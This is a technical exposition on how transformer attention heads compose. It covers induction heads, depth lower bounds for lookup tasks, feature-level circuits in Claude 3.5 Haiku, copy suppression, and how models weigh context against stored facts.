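Elhage and colleagues first noticed induction heads from their attention patterns on ordinary text, where the heads often attended to an earlier copy of the token that came next. This pattern could also come from learned statistics about which tokens usually go together, so they also ran the model on a sequence of tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. The heads still attended to the token after the previous copy of the current one. Those statistics don't help with random tokens, so this is strong evidence that the heads follow the repetition itself.

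The weights gave a second kind of evidence. The mechanism requires a matching table $M$ and a copying OV matrix, and both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both. Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads partly for their strong key composition with the previous-token head, but they argued that this didn't guarantee positive eigenvalues, because a table that reduced attention between matching tokens would be just as large.

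To measure composition, they multiplied the matrix through which the later head reads by the matrix through which the earlier head writes. For key composition, the measure was

$$
\frac{\lVert W^2_{QK} W^1_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W^2_{QK} \rVert_F\, \lVert W^1_{OV} \rVert_F} ,
$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They then subtracted the value expected for random matrices. The diagram they first published showed only one significant kind of composition in the model, namely key composition between a single first-layer head and the induction heads.

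That diagram was wrong. To save computing time, their software moved a matrix from one end of a product to the other. This is harmless for eigenvalues, but it can change the Frobenius norm. With

$$
A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},
$$

The product $AB$ is zero, but $BA$ is not. The software in effect measured whether a later head's query uses the directions that an earlier head writes to. Induction heads score highly on this measure, but most other composition doesn't show up in it.

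The corrected diagram still shows the previous-token head feeding the keys of the induction heads, but it shows more composition than the first version did. Two of the induction heads also depend on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, so they may match more than one token of context. This would help to distinguish "Later, Barack" from other uses of "Barack". The correction also slightly weakens the reply about circularity, because the faulty measure already favoured heads whose queries lined up with the previous-token records, though it couldn't favour positive matches over negative ones.

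*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tests whether first-layer heads work by composition, in which case their direct contribution to the output should hardly matter. The researchers trained a two-layer model on a synthetic task, recorded the second layer's attention patterns and values, and held them fixed while removing the first-layer heads' outputs. Accuracy fell only from 99.99% to 99.98%.

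### Four subspaces in the trained weights

We can also look for the mechanism in all the weights of a small model. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues trained an attention-only model with two layers and one head per layer (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025). Each input listed several items, each followed by its label, and then repeated one of the items. The model had to give that item's label.

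They found that the model uses only four subspaces of the residual stream:

| Subspace | What it holds | Route to the output |
|---|---|---|
| First | Token and position embeddings | Direct path |
| Second | Embeddings that the first head has moved | First head |
| Third | Embeddings that the second head has moved | Second head |
| Fourth | First-head output that the second head has moved | Virtual head |

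The architecture always gives two heads in successive layers four routes, but training determines which of these routes carry the computation. Muşat and colleagues rewrote the weight matrices so that each row and column stood for a token or a position in one of the subspaces. In each of the model's three steps, a single block of the matrix dominated. The first head matches each position with the one before it. The second head matches the query item's own embedding with the item that the first head has moved to each label. The output layer reads the third subspace, which holds the label that the second head has copied.

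The comparison is clearer in a simplified model, where Muşat and colleagues stored each head's output beside its input instead of adding the two. They proved that training could change this model's weights in only 19 independent ways, assuming that all weights start at zero, that each training step uses the whole data distribution, and that rotating the data doesn't change its distribution. Four of the 19 numbers that describe the weights set how much the output takes from each of the four routes, and of these only the number for the second head grew large. The numbers for query composition and for matching raw embeddings with each other also stayed small.

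Three numbers grew in all: one for attending from a label to its item, one for matching the query with the item moved to the label's position, and one for copying the label to the output. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these, the model learned the task slightly faster.

The direct path was useless in this task because the items and labels were random, so the current item alone gave no information about its label. The experiment shows how cleanly training can build the induction mechanism when no other mechanism helps.

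*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two single-head layers without MLPs are enough for induction. It also finds a similar division of labour, in which the first layer can select tokens by position alone and the second by content alone.

### How large would one layer have to be?

Could a one-layer model do induction by some less obvious method? Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that it would have to be very large for long texts. In their version of the task, the model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one. If a one-layer model with $h$ heads, vectors of length $m$ and numbers of $p$ bits does this for texts of length $n$, then

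$$
hmp = \Omega(n) ,
$$

which means that the product must grow at least in proportion to $n$. Two layers can do the task with a fixed number of heads, vectors of fixed length, and a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

The proof turns the model into a way for two people to communicate. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, $f_1, \dots, f_k$. Bob wants to know one of them, and only he knows which. They write the text

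$$
c_1\, f_1\, c_2\, f_2\, \dots\, c_k\, f_k\; ? ,
$$

where Bob sets $c_i$ to "?" just before the bit he wants and to 0 everywhere else. The last token is "?", so the correct output is the bit that followed the earlier "?".

In a one-layer model, the value of each of Alice's tokens, and its score before the softmax, depend only on that token, its position and the final "?". Alice can therefore compute her tokens' part of the attention average without knowing where Bob put his "?". For each head, she sends Bob the average of her values and their total weight. Bob adds his own tokens and finishes the calculation. Her message takes $hmp$ bits, up to a constant factor. But Bob might have wanted any of the $k$ bits, where $k$ is about half of $n$, so the message must hold enough information to recover them all.

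This argument fails with two layers because, by the second layer, the stream at $f_i$ can include a record of $c_i$. Alice doesn't know $c_i$, so she can no longer summarise her part alone. The previous-token head writes such a record in the Barack text.

The theorem allows any processing of single positions before and after the attention layer, so adding an MLP to the one-layer model doesn't avoid the limit. But the theorem is about how the attention layer's required size grows with text length, and it isn't very restrictive at the lengths that Elhage and colleagues used. Their one-layer models typically had 12 heads of width 64. With 16-bit numbers, those heads can carry 12,288 bits to the last position, while Alice's string for a text of 2,047 tokens has only 1,023 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why those models lacked induction heads. Training may have failed to find a one-layer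 method. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues in which one-layer models were hard to train on an induction task and two-layer models were not.

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) gives similar caveats for its one-layer result, which concerns looking up the output of one function in the table of another. The result applies only when the tables are large compared with the layer, and it shows only that the model must sometimes make errors.

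### Longer chains of lookups

Some questions need several lookups in a row. In "Smith Jones. Barack Smith. Barack", a lookup from the final "Barack" finds the earlier "Barack" and gives the word after it, "Smith". A second lookup, from that "Smith", finds the earlier "Smith" and gives "Jones". The $k$-hop task requires a chain of $k$ such lookups.

The obvious method uses one layer to record previous tokens and then one layer for each lookup, or $k+1$ layers. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, prove that far fewer are enough. A model with one head per layer and vectors of fixed length can do the task in

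$$
\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2
$$

layers. The saving is possible because every position can work at the same time. Once each position has found where its own single lookup leads, it can attend to that position and fetch the result of the lookup already made there, which gives it a result two lookups away. Repeating this gives results four and then eight lookups away. A head that follows such a pointer needs query composition to know where to attend, and value composition to bring back a result that an earlier head produced.

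Sanford and colleagues also argue that the depth can't be much smaller, but their argument depends on an unproven conjecture. The conjecture is that a network of computers with limited memory can't quickly tell one large ring of connected points from two rings half as large. If it is true, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to $\log k$ when the chains are long and the vectors aren't too large.

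These theorems concern what some choice of weights can express. To see what training finds, Sanford and colleagues trained models with two to six layers on texts of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet. Each model practised chains of every length from 0 to 16 and was told which length to use:

| Layers | Longest chain in the construction | Chains that trained models did well on |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | up to 4 |
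| 5 | 15 | up to 8 |
| 6 | 31 | up to 16, the longest tested |

Each extra layer roughly doubled the length that the models could learn. The figures in the last column are rough, but on closer analysis Sanford and colleagues place the threshold at the same formula as in the construction. The attention patterns closely matched the construction's intermediate lookups. These results are good evidence that training can find the parallel method, but the models were trained on short chains as well as long ones, which may have made the method easier to find, and ordinary text does not provide such organised training.

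Doubling works only when each position can do its lookup in advance. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) studies a task where positions can't do this. The text gives a series of function tables, followed by other inputs, and each step of the calculation needs the previous step's result and one of those inputs. Positions in the tables can't attend to the later inputs, so they can't compute the intermediate results in advance. The paper proves, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that $L$ layers aren't enough for $L$ steps unless the model's size grows as some power of the text length. With $L+1$ layers, the size can grow much more slowly.

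However, the theorem only rules out models for which the product of heads, head width and bits is at most a tiny power of $n$, $n^{2^{-4L}}$. For two layers ($L = 2$) and a text of a million tokens ($n = 10^6$), this limit is about 1.06, which every real model exceeds. The theorem shows that depth matters for sufficiently long texts, but it sets no practical limit on current models.

That task is hard because of the order in which information appears. If every position could attend in both directions, a number of layers proportional to $\log L$ would be enough. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) also uses two-way attention, in a construction for finding routes through a graph. With $k \ge 3$ layers, the construction can look ahead $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps, which is 5 steps with five layers and 33 with eight.

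A model can also write intermediate results into the text and read them back. Chen, Peng and Wu show that this lets one layer do their $L$-step task by writing out $L$ steps. For the $k$-hop task, Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer model must write at least $k$ intermediate tokens unless it is very large, so it loses the benefit of doubling.

Adding heads to a single layer helps with some of these tasks, but *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that one attention-only layer with $k$ heads can't do a chain of $k+1$ lookups. The proof encodes parity (whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones) as a chain of lookups. Two-bit parity is XOR, which Shlegeris solved with two heads.

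An induction head could search for earlier copies of the last three tokens instead of just the last one. This would make the match more specific without adding a lookup, unlike following a longer chain. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough to match a context of any fixed length. According to the paper, earlier constructions either used three layers or needed more heads as the context grew.

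### Multi-step circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Attention heads can compose in toy models, but this doesn't establish how large models do induction. Elhage and colleagues report that large models also form many induction heads through key composition with previous-token heads. Later work at Anthropic traced such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 language model.

Kamath and colleagues described the residual stream in terms of features. A feature is a direction in the stream found by a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network, and researchers name it after the texts in which it is active. The attention score before the softmax is the product of the stream at the query position, $W_{QK}$, and the stream at the key position, so they could split it into a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. The calculation is the same as the expansion into embeddings and head outputs, with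 features in place of both.

They applied this to "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". They found two steps:

1. At "Sally", a group of heads attends to the first "Aunt". The main reason is a match between "first name" features at "Sally" and features at "Aunt" for a title that comes before a name. The heads carry over the information that the previous token was "Aunt".
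2. At the second "Aunt", another group of heads attends to "Sally". The match partly reflects a general search for names and partly a search for names of aunts and uncles. The heads carry over "Sally" and activate features that promote it as the next word.

To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads computed their keys. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. Other heads could still read the word "Sally", so this is direct evidence that the chosen heads needed the suppressed features to find it. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the others, less than half as many were enough, which suggests that other heads otherwise compensate.

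The circuit has the same two steps as the toy induction head, but the matching is less literal. The first head in the toy models attends one position back regardless of the tokens, whereas in Haiku the kind of word matters in both steps. Kamath and colleagues left out the effect of position, which probably matters too. Several matches can also contribute to the attention score at once. When the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", one part of the score comes from matching "Mary" with a record that the previous token was "Mary", and another comes from matching the two names as names of an aunt.

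In *HeadVis* (2026), Luger, Kamath and colleagues studied heads in the same model on ordinary text. Induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. One matches rhymes. At the end of a line that finishes with "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" and promotes another line break. The query contains a feature for the sound of the word, and the key contains a feature for a line break after that sound. The OV circuit copies the line break, so only the matching differs from literal induction. Other heads match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle".

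Luger and colleagues also found key composition unrelated to induction. In a text about Zambia, a head in the middle layers attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated earlier "a", because the position of "a" held a feature for Zambia. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and that earlier head's OV circuit writes the features that the later head's key reads. The later head tends to connect places that don't belong together, so matching Ivory Coast with Zambia fits its usual behaviour.

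Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. The median for the other African countries tested was 0.27, so a mismatch generally increases attention, though seldom as much as in the original text. These swaps test how the later head uses the feature. The evidence that the earlier head supplied it comes from that head's attention and OV circuit, which is weaker evidence than removing the head and seeing the feature disappear would be.

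Composition can also let a model use a judgement made at one position in a text to produce an answer at another. Kamath and colleagues asked the model in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. They found a "correct answer" feature at option B and a group of heads whose keys read this feature and that carry the letter to the final position. When they moved the feature to another option, the model's answer changed to that option. They could only partly explain how the model produced the feature, because the relevant inputs lay in the part of the model's activity that the autoencoder failed to describe.

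When a model was asked whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two fit, and another group did so if they didn't. Both groups wrote their results to the residual stream, and later layers converted these into "Yes" or "No". Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also responded to whether "18+5=23" is correct.

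Most of these case studies follow one prompt at a time, and a head's role in one prompt may be a small part of what it does. For example, Luger and colleagues found a head that links the two tokens of a year, the pieces of a long word, and successive line breaks. The method also explains scores rather than attention weights, so it can miss cases where a head attends to one token only because another is absent. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* uses a different method to find small subspaces of queries and keys in large models that match words by category or link an item with its attributes. Its results support the view that a few interpretable matches can drive a head's attention, but only for single heads rather than chains of them.

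### How far do MLPs take part?

Induction doesn't require MLPs. Elhage and colleagues found it in attention-only models, and Muşat and colleagues left MLPs out because their task didn't need them. The depth theorems of Sanford and colleagues let the model apply any function to each position between attention layers, and they show that even such ideal MLPs can't replace an attention layer.

In a large model, MLPs can still compute the information that attention heads match. A head can compare the sounds of "gleam" and "dream", or use the fact that a banana is yellow, only if an earlier part of the model has already worked out that information from the tokens. An MLP could supply such facts about single words or short phrases, but neither study traces where the model computes them.

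The method of Kamath and colleagues splits each link between features in neighbouring layers into a sum of three parts, one through attention, one through the MLP and one that stays in the residual stream. Their case studies follow the attention part and don't report how large the MLP part is. The MLP part is also harder to interpret, because the MLP is nonlinear and its measured effect may hold only for the prompt being studied. The two steps of the "Aunt Sally" circuit therefore explain how information moves between the words much better than they explain how the model came to represent "Sally" as the name of an aunt.

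## What happens when the current token and the context favour different words?

When the current token and the context favour different words, the prediction depends on how much each adds to the logits. The following arithmetic illustrates this for the Barack text, using invented numbers and only two candidates, "Obama" and "Smith".

Let the direct path give "Obama" a logit of 4 and "Smith" a logit of 0. An induction head, which finds the earlier "Barack" and copies the word after it, adds 6 times its attention weight $w$ on "Smith" to the logit of "Smith". Then

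$$P(\text{Smith}) = \frac{e^{6w}}{e^{4} + e^{6w}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{4-6w}} .$$

| Attention weight on "Smith" | Logit of "Smith" | Probability of "Smith" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.27 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 5.4 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.88 |

Adding $x$ to a word's logit multiplies its odds against any other word by $e^x$. The direct path makes "Obama" $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely as "Smith". At a weight of 0.9, the head multiplies the odds of "Smith" by $e^{5.4}$, or about 221, which leaves "Smith" ahead by about four to one. The direct path still lowers the probability of "Smith", which would be above 0.99 with the same head and no direct preference for "Obama". With that preference, the probability can't exceed 0.88, because an attention weight can't exceed one.

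A longer text can also change which word the model favours, even with the same weights. In the earlier example of an induction head, lengthening the text from nine tokens to 1,000 cut the attention on "Smith" from 95% to 13%. Here, the same drop in attention would lower the probability of "Smith" from more than 80% to about 4%.

### Global bigrams and bigrams from the context

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) designed a task that mixes the two kinds of evidence. They generated sequences of characters in which each character depends on the one before it. After most characters, the next one follows global bigram frequencies, which come from a Shakespeare text with 65 distinct characters and are the same in every sequence. The exceptions are a few trigger characters. Each sequence has a randomly chosen output character for each trigger, and that output follows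 the trigger every time. For example, "a" might always be followed by "b" in one sequence and by "k" in another.

Once a trigger has appeared in a sequence, its output is certain, but the model can find that output only in the context. A transformer with two layers and one head per layer predicted these outputs with over 99% accuracy when every sequence used the same triggers, and with 95% accuracy when the triggers also varied. A one-layer model reached only about 55%. Its head can't pick out the characters that followed the trigger, because no earlier layer has recorded which character came before each one. Bietti and colleagues tentatively suggest a similar explanation. The one-layer model still does far better than chance, probably because the right output tends to be unusually common in its sequence.

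To see where a two-layer model could keep each kind of bigram, they simplified it and fixed its embeddings at random values. Long random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so a matrix can store associations between them:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top , \qquad v_j^\top W u_i \approx \alpha_{ij} .$$

Multiplying $W$ by $u_i$ retrieves the vectors associated with it, each with its own strength $\alpha_{ij}$. A matrix of this kind is called an associative memory. Three of them make up the induction mechanism. The first head's QK matrix associates each position with the one before it. The second head's QK matrix associates each trigger with the record of that trigger that the first head writes. Its OV matrix associates each character with the vector that raises the same character's logit. A fourth matrix, in a linear feed-forward layer, holds the global bigrams:

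$$W_F = \sum_{i,j} \log \pi_b(j \mid i)\; w_U(j)\, w_E(i)^\top .$$

Here $\pi_b(j \mid i)$ is the global probability of $j$ after $i$, and $w_E$ and $w_U$ are the embedding and unembedding vectors. When the current character is $i$, this layer adds about $\log \pi_b(j \mid i)$ to the logit of $j$, as the best zero-layer model does. The direct path can't do this here because random embeddings make every entry of $W_U W_E$ close to zero.

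If the triggers are the same in every sequence, $W_F$ can leave them out, and nothing competes with the induction head. If they vary, a character may be a trigger in one sequence and an ordinary character in the next. Bietti and colleagues found that their models usually followed the induction head in this case, but tended to follow the global bigrams when the retrieved character was already among the most likely global continuations.

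A short calculation suggests why this is sensible. Suppose that $q$ has occurred once, followed by $o$. If $q$ is a trigger, $o$ had a 1 in 65 chance of following it, because the outputs are uniformly random. Otherwise, the chance was $\pi_b(o \mid q)$. When that probability is 0.001, the pair is about 15 times as likely if $q$ is a trigger as if it isn't. When it is 0.3, the pair is about 20 times less likely if $q$ is a trigger. Seeing $o$ after $q$ is therefore good evidence for copying if $o$ is a rare continuation, but evidence against it if $o$ is common. A head that added a fixed amount to whatever it retrieved couldn't account for this difference, because the right amount depends on both characters.

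*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) analyses a two-layer model's output when two different characters have followed $q$ in the context. The output depends on the global bigram probabilities and on how often each character has followed $q$.

### A generic word against the right one

In English, the competing word is often generic. Given "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small ranks "Mary" first, followed by "them", "the" and "John". Neither "them" nor "the" occurs in the prompt, but both often follow "to". Chen, Bruna and Bietti report this example in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024). They call a bigram prediction such as "to the" a distributional association and contrast it with in-context reasoning, which combines several tokens.

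Chen, Bruna and Bietti studied this case by adding noise to the task of Bietti and colleagues. In training, the character after a trigger is equally likely to be the correct output for that sequence or a noise character that is the same in all sequences. A two-layer transformer learned to split its prediction about equally between the two. When they removed its second MLP, it gave the correct output a probability of about 0.98. The MLP had been supplying the noise character, and the attention layers the correct one. The second-layer head had learned to attend to correct outputs that followed earlier triggers and to skip noise characters that followed others.

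Removing the MLP makes the model worse at its training task, where the noise character is the right answer half the time. The model also needs an MLP to store the two associations separately. In a model without one, the attention layer's value matrix stored both. Chen, Bruna and Bietti found the noise in directions where this matrix had small singular values, meaning that it multiplies vectors along them by small factors. For a simplified memory with two possible outputs, they proved that after long training, keeping only the direction with the largest singular value removes almost all the noise.

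For trained language models, they used a gentler intervention called LASER, from Sharma and colleagues, which replaces a weight matrix with a low-rank approximation and so drops its smallest singular directions. Applied to MLP weights in Pythia 1B, it changed the predictions after "Madrid is located in" as follows:

| | "the" | "Spain" | "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.499 | 0.079 | 0.069 |
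| After LASER | 0.027 | 0.300 | 0.002 |

The ratio of "Spain" to "the" rose from 0.16 to 11.3. In 100 sentences like the one about Mary and John, the ratio of the correct name to "the" rose from 2.3 to 12.3. The paper gives both ratios for training step 14,000, about a tenth of the way through Pythia's training.

These effects are large, but "the" was not a mistake, because the full model continued with "the north of Spain", which is true. The prompt also doesn't say which country Madrid is in, so "Spain" has to come from the model's weights. Chen, Bruna and Bietti count predicting "Spain" as in-context reasoning because the model must combine "Madrid" with "located in". The experiment therefore shows that some MLP weights promote generic words, but not that removing those weights weakens stored associations in general.

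LASER had mixed results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With one worked example in the prompt, it raised the accuracy of the model Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 44.7% to 46.1%. With eight examples, the usual number, it lowered Phi-3's accuracy from 82.7% to 82.3% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 56.0% to 53.8%.

Removing a competitor helps only if some other path already favours the right answer. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where none did. The prompts define endings for made-up words. "Big" adds "-or", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak". One example shows that "big one zud" becomes "zud-or-um", and the model must then give the form for "big many wug". The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but copying the ending from the nearest example gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six gave the copied form at least 70% of the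 two answers' combined probability, and eight gave it at most 30%.

Yang and colleagues then continued training SmolLM2-360M with a penalty on ten heads that favoured the copied form. The heads' attention to the misleading ending fell almost to zero, but the model still never produced the correct form. Unlike in the noisy task, where attention had already computed the right output before anyone removed the MLP, no part of this model had assembled the right answer. In other models, silencing copying heads shifted the balance between the two forms, but no set of five heads accounted for most of the effect of blocking attention to the misleading ending.

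### Heads that lower a predicted token

An attention head can also subtract from a logit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied a head of this kind in the eleventh of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, known as L10H7. Its main job is to lower words that earlier layers are about to copy from the text. With "All's fair in love and", it works like this:

1. Components in earlier layers predict that "love" will come next, because it has just occurred.
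2. The residual stream at "and" now contains this prediction, and L10H7 makes its query from it. The query matches the key at the earlier "love".
3. The head attends to "love", and its OV circuit lowers the logit of "love". This makes "war" more likely.

The weights support this description. McDougall and colleagues computed the head's OV table, using the first MLP's output in place of the raw embeddings. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, a token's effect on its own logit is among the ten most negative in its column. They also made queries from the unembedding vectors, which stand for predicted tokens. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, a token's query matches its own key better than any other token's key.

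To test this description on ordinary text, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except lowering the logits of tokens that the model already predicts and that occur in the context. What remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. This is high for a single head, but they don't explain what determines how strongly it acts in each context.

With a head like this, the effect of one path depends on what the others have already predicted. In the invented example, "Smith" has a logit of 5.4 when the induction head's attention weight is 0.9. If a suppressing head then subtracts 2, the probability of "Smith" drops from 0.80 to 0.35 and "Obama" becomes the more likely word. The head can't lower the logit of "Obama" the same way, because "Obama" doesn't occur in the text. Copy suppression therefore shifts the prediction away from the context and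 towards the current token's usual continuation, which is wrong in this case. Over ordinary text, however, L10H7 lowers the model's loss by correcting overconfident copying.

When both candidates occur in the context, suppression can help the model choose between them. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied Pythia models on sentences like "John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that has occurred only once. They found that in each of three models, the head that contributed most to the right choice attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. In the 160-million-parameter model, that mention gets 93% of the head's attention.

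Replacing this head's output with its average cut the correct name's mean lead from 3.79 to 1.13 logits, but the correct name was still ahead in 78% of prompts. In the 410M and 1B models, the same replacement cut the lead by 1.76 and 1.59 logits, and the correct name was still ahead in 90% and 99% of prompts. Suppression therefore increases the correct name's lead but isn't the only source of it.

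Dahiya and Blondin also copied each head's final weights into an early version of the same model that still preferred the repeated name. In the smallest model, the correct name went from 0.75 logits behind the repeated name to 0.85 ahead. Across the three models, copying the weights closed between 35% and 68% of the gap to the fully trained model. This is stronger evidence than removal alone because it shows that the head's weights can reverse the preference in a model that otherwise favours the wrong name.

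Heads can also lower the score of an expected answer that an instruction or a "not" has ruled out. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identifies five heads in Gemma 3-12B-IT that help lower the score of the answer the model would have given without the negation. Restoring these heads' outputs to their values on the prompt without the negation shifted the normalised gap between the old and new answers by 21.4%, compared with 2.1% for random sets of heads. In the smaller Gemma 3-4B-IT, the shifts were 29.5% and 12.0%. A few heads clearly matter in both models, but most of the change under negation must come from elsewhere.

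### Stored facts and false statements

Much of the research on conflicts in larger models uses prompts that contradict a known fact. Unlike a bigram, a stored fact usually depends on several tokens, but it competes with a copied word in a similar way. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, used prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". GPT-2 gave the true answer to only 412 of 10,000 such prompts.

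They then strengthened L10H7 and another late head by multiplying their attention weights on the false answer. GPT-2 gave the true answer to 5,032 prompts when the weights were five times as large, and to 5,274 when they were ten times as large. When they were a hundred times as large, it gave the true answer to only 70, because such extreme weights made it produce unrelated words.

Ortu and colleagues described these heads as suppressing false statements. If McDougall and colleagues are right, the heads should suppress any copied word, true or false. To test this, Campregher and colleagues put the true answer in the first sentence instead of a false one. Strengthening the heads now made the models less accurate. At ten times the normal weight, GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B each gave the right answer less than 70% of the time. This is good evidence that the heads suppress copied words in general.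 *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) agrees that a few late heads dominate this competition, and that those favouring the fact do so by lowering the false answer rather than raising the true one.

Suppressing the false answer doesn't guarantee that a stored fact replaces it. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name already contained the true answer. With the heads at ten times their normal strength, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. Much of the apparent recall may therefore have been copying from the subject's name.

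The heads' roles also vary with the subject matter, more so in the larger model. One head in Pythia 6.9B favoured the false answer when the answer was a location and the true answer when it was a language. Its effect averaged close to zero over all prompts, so a search for important heads could easily have missed it.

### Weakening a stored answer before it reaches the logits

Attention can outweigh what the direct path adds but can't change it. Attention heads can also affect what an MLP adds, because they write to the residual stream that the MLP reads.

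*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) tested what happens when the context contradicts a stored fact, using models that accept both text and images. Each prompt made a false statement about a person, building or artwork, then named or showed that entity and asked about the same fact. When the researchers blocked attention from the entity's name to the false statement, starting in the first layer and leaving all other attention intact, the models' preference moved strongly towards the stored fact. Most of that shift disappeared when they also restored the MLP outputs at the name to their values from a normal run. So in a normal run, attention to the false statement weakens the MLP outputs that would otherwise supply the fact.

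Blocking attention made little difference when the prompt used an image instead of the name. Paraselli and colleagues argue that the models take longer to identify an entity in an image, so the context acts too late to weaken the early MLPs. Gemma-3-12B gave the stored answer for a building's country in 2% of cases when the prompt named the building and in 83% when it showed a picture.

Not every model shows this pattern. The larger Gemma-3-27B gave the stored country in under 4% of cases either way, and Ministral-3-8B gave it in 89% of cases even when the prompt named the building. The team traced the mechanism only in smaller models, mostly on the types of question with the largest gaps. The experiments test recall of facts, so they don't show whether context also weakens an MLP's simple bigram predictions.

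### The balance across models and wordings

Recent models usually follow the context when it makes a single claim. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models did so in at least 94% of both low-certainty and high-certainty cases. The fifth, Llama 4 Maverick, followed the context in 94.7% of low-certainty cases but only 72.0% of high-certainty ones.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found much more variation. They gave 31 models prompts that name a false capital for a country and then ask for its capital. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, partly because small models know fewer facts. The rank correlation between a model's size and its rate of memorised answers was 0.48. In 17 of the models, memorised answers were clearly more common for countries that people write about often, as one would expect if frequent associations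 have higher logits. In Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, frequency made no difference.

The wording of the question alone changed the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points in Qwen3-14B. Pythia 2.8B answered from the context 93% of the time, up from 29%, when 128 unrelated tokens about plant cells were put between the false statement and the question. Extra text lowered that rate in several Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, by up to 28 and 39 points respectively. It must do more than spread the heads' attention more thinly, as in the invented example, because that alone should have lowered the rate in Pythia too.

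When Fouilhé and colleagues also applied the logit lens after each layer, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. This fits the evidence that late heads select between them, although the logit lens could have missed an earlier preference. The late heads may not have fixed roles, however. Fouilhé and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues in which heads that promoted the context and heads that promoted memory could swap roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly.

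## In what order does training build the two kinds of path?

A transformer starts training with random weights, so at first neither the direct path nor the attention paths favour the right words. The model first gets better at predicting from the current token alone, and only later at predicting by matching earlier tokens, often after a long period in which the loss barely falls. This order is largely due to how the gradient reaches each set of weights.

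### Splitting the gradient of an embedding

Let $e_a$ be the embedding of token $a$, and let $u_b$ be the row of $W_U$ for candidate $b$. Because the logits are a sum over paths, the gradient of the loss with respect to $e_a$ is also a sum over paths. *Context Staircase* splits this gradient into a direct part, a part for each attention layer and a part for each MLP.

When $a$ is the current token, a training step raises the logit of the token that came next and lowers every logit in proportion to the probability the model gave it. Through the direct path, this moves $e_a$ in the direction

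$$
p(a) \sum_b \big( p(b \mid a) - \bar q(b \mid a) \big)\, u_b ,
$$

where $\bar q(b \mid a)$ is the model's probability for $b$, averaged over all texts that end in $a$. The first term pulls the embedding towards the unembedding vectors of the tokens that follow $a$, each weighted by how often it does so. In the earlier example, the vector for "Obama" gets a weight of 0.9 in the pull on "Barack". At the start of training, $\bar q$ is about the same for every candidate, so only the first term distinguishes "Barack" from equally common words.

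The direct part disappears once the model's average predictions match the bigram frequencies, which is the condition we derived for the direct-path table. Any further improvement has to come from the context.

The attention part starts out much weaker. A head's values give $e_a$ a gradient whenever $a$ occurs in the text so far. This gradient reflects which tokens come next at later positions, weighted by how much those positions attend to $a$. An untrained head spreads its attention roughly evenly, so each token in a 1,000-token text gets about a thousandth of it. The gradient also passes through the head's value and output matrices, which start small, and the parts that come through the queries and keys contain even more small factors.

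Early in training, an MLP's input is mostly the current token's embedding, so its part of the gradient reflects the same next-token frequencies as the direct part. Once the attention outputs grow to about the size of the embeddings, the MLP's input is a mixture of tokens, and its gradient starts to reflect combinations of them.

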